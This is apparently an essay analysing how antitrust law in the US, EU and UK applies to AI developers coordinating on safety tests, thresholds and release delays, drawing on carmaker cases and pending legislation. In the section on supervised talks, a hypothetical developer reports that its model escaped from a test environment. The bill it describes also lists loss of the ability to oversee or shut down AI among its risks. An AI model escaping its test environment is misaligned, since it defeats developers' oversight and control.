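AI developers cannot count on the 20 per cent discount, because a limit on technical development is no longer a new kind of case. The treaty had always listed such limits among its examples of forbidden agreements, although BMW thought even the discounted fine was too harsh in "uncharted legal territory".

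Daimler paid no fine because it reported the cartel in December 2015. Its immunity saved it about €727 million, according to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, which reprints the Commission's press release. Volkswagen applied for leniency seven months later and received a 45 per cent reduction. Immunity makes a secret agreement unstable because each member knows another could report it and escape the fine. Developers that publicly announced a pacing agreement would have less to report, but a private understanding about release dates could still collapse if one of them reported it. A company that confessed could still face claims for damages from its customers.

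### What the German carmakers could do together

Because the case was new, the Commission's competition department also told the companies which cooperation it had no reason to investigate further. Its letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), gives reasons for each example:

- The companies could develop software for injecting AdBlue together, because each still programmed it for its own cars.
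- They could use the same filler neck, so that drivers could refill from any bottle or pump.
- They could set minimum quality requirements for parts, because each company remained free to demand more.
- They could concentrate their joint research on one type of cleaning system, because each remained free to develop others.
- They could discuss where drivers would be able to buy AdBlue, if they shared the data needed to forecast demand only in anonymous, combined form.

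By analogy, AI developers could share a testing tool or adopt a common format for reporting accidents. They could probably also agree on minimum security for model weights if each remained free to add stronger protection. An agreement not to offer better safeguards than the law requires would closely resemble the diesel agreement, even if developers reached it during otherwise lawful technical meetings.

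The European Commission later fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million for running a cartel on the recycling of old vehicles, according to Recycling Magazine's *Commission fines car manufacturers over end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel*. Mercedes-Benz avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The UK government's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) covers similar conduct in Britain, including how carmakers advertised their cars' recycling features.

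### California's deal with four carmakers

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to limit emissions from their new cars. The limits were stricter than the federal standards the Trump administration had proposed, but looser than California's existing standards. The deal therefore meant cleaner air only if the proposed federal standards would otherwise have applied.

The Justice Department opened an inquiry in August. Its lawyers suspected that the companies had agreed to sell fewer high-emission cars, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Preliminary Review of Allegations Concerning the Antitrust Division's Handling of the Automakers* (2024). Suppose a company sells 100,000 vehicles a year, and its large cars emit 200 grams per mile while its small cars emit 100. To average 150 grams, it can sell 50,000 large cars, but to average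 125, it can sell only 25,000. It can still sell 100,000 vehicles in total, but people who want a large car may have to pay more.

One of the department's lawyers told the inspector general that antitrust specialists disagree about such cases. Some think an agreement on product design can violate antitrust law by itself, while others would also require proof that it affected prices or output. He took the first view, and thought an agreement that eliminates competition is unlawful even if it reduces pollution. Other lawyers in the department objected to the inquiry and argued that the carmakers had a "powerful" defence under the doctrine that protects joint lobbying.

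The department never had to settle that argument. The published terms had one signature block for all four companies and included the words "we all agree", which made it look as if the companies had promised something to each other. The companies said that each had dealt separately with California, and one described the terms as an offer from the state that it could not negotiate. The department formally asked each company whether the four had an agreement with each other. All of them said no, and the department closed the inquiry in January 2020. Shepardson (2020) reports in *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal* that the companies learned of this on 7 February.

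This result does not establish that competitors may agree among themselves to do more for the public. In a letter to a senator, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) said that an agreement among the four carmakers would have been a potential antitrust violation whatever its subject, and that California's involvement would not in itself have been a defence.

The inquiry was politically controversial, partly because it opened the day after President Trump criticised the deal on Twitter. The inspector general did not find enough evidence of improper political influence to expand the review, although emails from an official in another part of the department were troubling. A federal government that opposes a safety deal between AI developers and one state could likewise investigate the developers, and even a short inquiry may discourage others from joining.

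### Which case would a delay of AI models resemble?

The table compares the three carmaker cases:

| | American smog case | German diesel case | California deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the public** | Allegedly delayed protection | Agreed not to exceed the legal minimum | More protection than the proposed federal standards |
| **What it concerned** | Partly the installation date | How well the product cleaned exhaust | Emissions from new cars |
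| **Regulators' part** | Encouraged joint research | Set the legal minimum | Agreed terms with each company |
| **Result** | Settlement without a trial or admission | Fines after the companies admitted taking part | No agreement among the carmakers found |

A common release date for AI models looks most like the alleged agreement in the smog case. Both keep an available improvement from buyers until a date that competitors have chosen together, and both hold back a company that is ready earlier, as some carmakers allegedly were in 1961. A limit on how capable models may become is closer to the diesel agreement, because both restrict how good the product can be.

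The developers can answer that these comparisons overlook the difference between what the carmakers held back and what the developers did. A pollution control protects bystanders, so delaying it harms them as well as the buyer. A dangerous AI model can itself harm bystanders, so holding it back may protect them. Suppose a delay costs subscribers $120 million but removes a 1 per cent chance of a cyberattack that would cause $50 billion of damage. The expected benefit to the public is $500 million, about four times the subscribers' loss. On this view, the delay resembles a promise to sell fewer high-emission cars.

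That is a good argument about public policy, but it is less useful in American courts because the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected safety as a justification for restricting competition. The department closed its inquiry into the California deal because it found no agreement among the companies, so the deal is also a weak precedent for the developers.

The comparison with exhaust also has a practical weakness, because a model such as Claude Mythos Preview can help defenders as well as attackers. If Alder and Birch withheld such a model from everyone, they would delay software repairs as well as attacks. Giving defenders early access would reduce this problem, but a developer can do that without an agreement with other developers.

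Alder and Birch could follow California's example more closely by each signing a separate safety commitment with a regulator. Neither company would promise the other anything, but each might worry about losing customers if the other withdrew. A clause that ended Alder's commitment whenever Birch withdrew would ease that worry but also make the two contracts look more like an agreement between competitors. A regulator with the legal power to set the same rule for both companies would avoid both problems.

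If the companies did agree with each other, a minimum safety standard would be easier to defend than a release date, but it could have the same effect. Suppose they agreed not to release a model until its safeguards blocked 99 per cent of attempts at misuse. If both knew that neither could reach that level before June, the standard would work much like an agreement to wait until June, and their internal forecasts could be used as evidence against them.

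## Clearances and exemptions that other industries obtained

The European Commission told the German carmakers what they could safely do together only after it had investigated them. Companies in other industries have obtained that assurance in advance, either from an authority or through a statute. Three clauses between Alder and Birch show how much each route would cover:

> 1. Each company will give the other its results from tests for dangerous capabilities.
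> 2. Neither company will release a model without the safeguards in Schedule E if the model can break into more than a fifth of the test networks in Schedule D.
> 3. Each company will wait six months after its next model is ready before releasing it.

### Letters from the Justice Department

Companies can describe a plan to the US Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The department reviews only proposed conduct, so companies cannot use the procedure to clear an agreement they are already carrying out.

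A well-known letter of June 1997 concerned MPEG-2, the video-compression standard used for DVDs and digital television. Sony, Philips, Columbia University and other patent owners wanted to form a patent pool, which would license 27 patents to manufacturers as one package through a company called MPEG LA.

A patent pool can lower prices. Suppose every video player needs two patents with different owners. Manufacturers would sell 12 million players if the patents were free, and one million fewer for each dollar of royalties per player. If each owner sets its royalty alone, both charge $4 per player, manufacturers sell 4 million players, and each owner earns $16 million. If they license together, they charge $6 in total, manufacturers sell 6 million players, and each owner earns $18 million. The price falls because the owners take into account that each royalty reduces the other owner's sales.

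If a video player needed only one of two patents, their owners would compete for manufacturers' business, and a pool would end that competition. The MPEG-2 owners therefore had an independent expert check that the standard needed each patent. They also remained free to license their patents separately.

Test results resemble the patents that every player needs, because Alder's findings are more useful alongside Birch's. But customers choose between the models, so a joint delay removes competition between them.

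In a July 2020 letter, the US Justice Department said it would not challenge a plan by Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca, Amgen and three other companies to share information about factories and raw materials for Covid-19 antibody treatments. The companies wanted to be able to quickly make more of whichever treatments worked. The department had promised to answer pandemic requests within seven days of receiving all the information it needed, whereas ordinary letters often take months, according to Just Security.

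Both plans promised to increase supply, so neither is much of a precedent for the six-month delay. A business review letter also protects companies only from the department that wrote it, and the department can later change its position. In 2010 the software company Nero brought an antitrust suit against MPEG LA over the pool. A judge dismissed the suit, but the letter had not prevented Nero from filing it. If a court found that Alder and Birch's delay cost subscribers $120 million, the two companies would owe $360 million after trebling, even if they had a letter from the department.

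A promise may also outlast the official who made it. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the acting head of the Antitrust Division left at the end of June 2026. Stanley Woodward has led the division since, while the Senate considers President Trump's nominee, Adam Candeub.

### Guidelines and the cybersecurity statement

Companies can also rely on published guidelines. The guidelines on competitor collaboration that the agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024 included two safe zones. The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members had no more than 20 per cent of the market, or a joint research project if at least three comparable research efforts existed outside it. If five developers were equally capable, two working together would have met the research condition, but three would not. Neither safe zone covered agreements that the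 per se rule forbids, such as a plain agreement to delay sales.

The agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. Just Security reports that several organisations, including the research group RAND, urged the agencies to address AI security in the replacement. In September 2026 the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance on AI safety, according to Mondaq.

The likely model is the 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on sharing technical information about cyber threats. The Justice Department applied the same approach later that year in a business review letter to CyberPoint, which planned a platform for companies to report attacks anonymously.

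Judges may find such guidance persuasive, as Mondaq notes, but it does not bind them, private plaintiffs or the states. Congress therefore went further in the *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* of 2015, which provides that companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Unlike the 2014 statement, this rule applies in private lawsuits and overrides conflicting state antitrust laws.

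The Act would cover only part of the first clause. A technical description of a flaw that Alder's model finds in a bank's software probably counts as threat information, but a score of 30 per cent on a hacking test or evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon probably does not. The protection is also temporary. Legis1 reports that one extension lasted only until 30 September 2026.

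### Joint research with single damages

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint ventures for research, development and testing. Congress passed the original version in 1984 and later extended it to cover joint production and standards work. A court must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, even in a private or state lawsuit. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. In the example above, the award would fall from $360 million to roughly $120 million.

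Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, used this procedure in 1988. Alder and Birch could set up a similar venture to test their models and share the results. According to Just Security, the procedure would rarely suit urgent safety work, because researchers often need to call a counterpart at another company without first drawing up a formal contract.

The statute does not protect restrictions on how members market or supply their own products, so it does not cover the six-month delay. It also generally does not protect restrictions on members' other research, which excludes most pacing agreements.

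The second clause combines a technical standard with a promise to withhold models that fail to meet it. The Act protects a standards body that develops the test, but not the companies that take part in the body's work. The promise to withhold models is again a restriction on supply.

### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the *Defense Production Act* goes furthest among the existing American routes to a clearance or exemption. If the president finds a threat to national defence, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to address it. An official supervises the meetings, and the companies must keep full records. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government extends it.

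A company that follows these rules has a defence in federal, state and private antitrust suits. It must prove that its conduct fell within the agreement, and it loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to set up an agreement that let manufacturers and distributors coordinate the supply of medical goods for the pandemic. It later set up plans under the agreement for items such as protective equipment, medicines and medical oxygen.

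The Act counts the protection of critical infrastructure as part of national defence, so the threat of a very large cyberattack could qualify. An agreement could plausibly cover all three clauses, because the Act does not require every agreement to increase supply. But using the Act to delay a product would be new, and the attorney general would have to explain why separate safety reviews would not work. Trump, who has publicly rejected a slowdown, would also have to sponsor one.

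### Clearances in Europe

Until 2004, companies could notify the European Commission of an agreement and ask for a binding exemption. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers that together had about 95 per cent of European sales. They had agreed to stop making or importing their least efficient machines. The Commission accepted that this restricted competition but estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of efficient machines.

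The washing-machine case is the best precedent for Alder and Birch's common threshold, because the manufacturers had also agreed to keep substandard products off the market for the public's benefit. It is a weaker precedent for the six-month delay, which would hold back good and bad models equally.

Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the four conditions of Article 101's exception. If an agreement raises a new question, they can ask the Commission for informal guidance. In April 2020 the Commission sent a letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, approving temporary cooperation on hospital medicines that were running short. The Commission can decline to write such a letter, and its letters do not bind national courts.

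Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on environmental agreements in 2023. It promised not to fine companies that discuss an agreement with it in advance and deal with any concerns it raises. In 2024 it used this policy to advise the conservation group WWF-UK on a plan for supermarkets to ask their suppliers to set climate targets.

The CMA usually compares the benefits and harms to the customers affected by an agreement. For climate agreements, it also counts benefits to other British consumers. Suppose that a delay costs AI subscribers £120 million and prevents £500 million of expected damage, including £50 million to subscribers. The delay would fail the usual comparison, because subscribers lose more than they gain, but would pass one that counted everyone. The climate exception does not extend to AI safety, so developers would have to persuade the CMA to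 create a similar one.

### What each route would cover

The table shows how each route applies to the three clauses. The entry for section 708 assumes that the government sponsors the agreement. The Senate bill in the table would exempt some AI safety agreements.

| Route | Protection from private and state suits | Sharing test results | Common threshold | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
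| Business review letter | None | Probably | Possibly | Very unlikely |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | None | Cyber threats only | No | No |
| 2015 cybersecurity Act, while in force | Exemption | Cyber threats only | No | No |
| Cooperative research Act | Rule of reason and single damages | Yes, in a joint venture | Only for the standards body | No |
| Section 708 | Defence | Yes | Probably | Possibly, but untested |
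| Senate bill of July 2026 | Defence if the companies prove their purpose | Yes, for listed risks | Probably | Yes, for listed risks |
| European Commission guidance | None | Probably | Possibly | Very unlikely |
| UK environmental guidance | None | No | No | No |

Developers can already get some legal protection for sharing test results, but protection for agreeing to delay a release requires either a presidential programme that nobody has tried for this purpose or a new statute.

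### Exemptions that Congress has granted

After the *Brown University* case, Congress gave universities a temporary antitrust exemption in 1994. Universities could agree on common principles for assessing financial need if they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. Congress renewed the exemption several times before it expired in 2022.

In 2022, former students sued 17 universities, claiming that some had favoured wealthy applicants and so did not qualify for an antitrust exemption limited to need-blind schools. Twelve universities settled for about $320 million in total. AI developers would face a similar risk if a statute protected only agreements made for safety, because subscribers could sue and try to prove another motive.

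In a more recent example, the NCAA sought protection from Congress after losing *Alston* in 2021. The Senate passed an exemption 77 to 22 in late September 2026, according to Skadden. Industries can sometimes get an exemption from Congress after losing in court, but it may take years.

### The bill for AI developers

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, covers more than the copying of American models. It would protect information sharing and joint delays aimed at any of six risks:

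- theft, distillation or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, if it seriously threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of these dangers substantially more likely
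- security weaknesses that could lead to any of these dangers or benefit one of the four countries

The bill covers limits on development and training as well as release, so it could protect a pacing agreement. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in advance, naming the risk and describing the planned restriction. In court, they would have to prove that any purpose other than reducing a listed risk was insubstantial. Alder could lose the exemption if emails showed that it also wanted to save $300 million on computing power.

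The companies would only have to notify the department, not get its approval. Alder and Birch could send the notice in the morning and begin the delay that afternoon. The notice would be confidential, so subscribers might not know why a new model was late. The bill has no expiry date and doesn't limit how long a delay could last.

The bill also lists conduct that the exemption for information sharing does not permit, including price fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but this list does not apply to the exemption for joint delays. Companies would still have to prove their safety purpose, but the bill should state that a delay cannot include an agreement on prices or customers.

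An earlier version, which the Congressional Record (2026) printed on 13 July, gave developers less protection. It protected exchanges of information about delaying AI but did not expressly protect agreements to delay it. It also denied protection if the attorney general decided that the companies were acting unreasonably or in bad faith. Ten days later, the new bill expressly protected such agreements and left disputes about the companies' purpose to a court.

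The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against foreign theft. The announcement from Senator Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes threat sharing and "defensive measures" but not release delays. Google's endorsement also refers to sharing threat information, and to working on standards and benchmarks. Support for the bill is therefore weak evidence of support for a joint slowdown.

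The bill's progress is uncertain. The July version was a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, and the Senate had not voted on it when it appeared in the Record. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Banks–Schiff proposal had become part of the defence bill.

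*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December. If neither the exemption nor the separate bill passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. One of the House sponsors, the Democrat George Whitesides, co-chairs a new House group on AI safety, which may help.

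### Do developers need an exemption?

Amodei's September essay asked for government support and mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote, according to Holland & Knight. An agency cannot waive the rights of private plaintiffs, so full protection for developers would have to come from Congress or an existing statute such as section 708. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

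OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who saw no need for a waiver, compared AI safety to airline safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The comparison supports sharing test results, since airlines exchange information about accidents and near misses, but not a joint delay, since each airline decides when to put a new aircraft into service.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, criticized the request on 15 September. He said that when companies ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), he describes the regulation as a barrier to entry protecting the leading companies from challengers. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. His concern is reasonable, because a costly safety test could exclude small developers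 while an exemption let the large ones stop competing with each other. Some smaller technology companies also fear that an exemption would strengthen the leaders, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Woodward was more encouraging. Mondaq reports that he suggested existing law left enough room for safety work. His offer to meet developers is useful for test results, but it does not protect them from private lawsuits. The subscribers filed *Buist* three days after Ferguson's remarks.

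Two officials from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said existing laws already covered "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". The threat of lawsuits may make each developer more careful on its own, but it works less well for catastrophes because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, said companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He added that antitrust law does not forbid legitimate cooperation on safety. Kanter is probably right about exchanging test results, and many safeguards need no coordination. His first statement is less convincing when a developer would lose its customers by waiting alone, as Alder would in the earlier examples.

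Much of this disagreement arises because people use the word "safety" for different kinds of agreement. OpenAI and Kanter were mainly defending cooperation that is probably already lawful, while Amodei wanted some coordination that is probably unlawful.

### Supervised talks or a narrow exemption

Some critics would let the companies talk without giving them an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". Writing in the Washington Monthly, they propose holding structured safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

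Officials could supervise such talks using procedures like those in Section 708. An official could approve the agenda, chair each meeting and keep a transcript, with antitrust lawyers present. Suppose one developer, Alder, reports that its model escaped from a test environment, and another, Birch, describes a fix. The official would allow that discussion but end it if Birch asked when Alder planned to launch the model. Afterwards, each company would decide alone whether to delay its release.

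This could work well for test results and perhaps for designing a common test. It would not protect companies that jointly delay a release, because they remain liable for an agreement that the government only encourages. Supervision would protect them only if it had the legal force of section 708 or a new statute.

Just Security gives an example of an agreement that might deserve an exemption. A recent executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review models before release. Several developers might be willing to allow 90 days, but each could fear losing customers if it did so alone. With an exemption, they could promise the longer review together. The government could instead require 90 days from every developer, but only if Congress gave it that power.

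According to Lawfare, Congress could write an exemption either by adding safety work to an existing statute, such as the one for joint research, or by modeling a new law on the 2015 cybersecurity Act. Amending the research statute would suit continuing projects, while the cybersecurity model would suit urgent warnings between companies that have no contract. An agreement to delay a release needs stricter conditions than joint projects or warnings do, because it directly withholds a product from customers.

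Those conditions could address much of Ferguson's concern. For example, an agency could approve each delay for up to 90 days, publish the reason after removing dangerous details, and end the delay early once the developers had fixed the problem. Smaller developers could take part on the same terms, and the exemption could expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. The Banks–Schiff bill has none of these limits.

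The progress of open-weight models is also a practical reason to keep delays short. Just Security cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity by mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. If the gap is four months, a six-month delay would continue for two months after comparable open-weight models had appeared.

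An expiry date would let Congress check whether developers had used the time for safety work. But companies might not invest in long projects, such as a shared testing centre, that could lose their protection in two years. Congress could permanently protect the exchange of test results and set an expiry date only for the power to delay releases.
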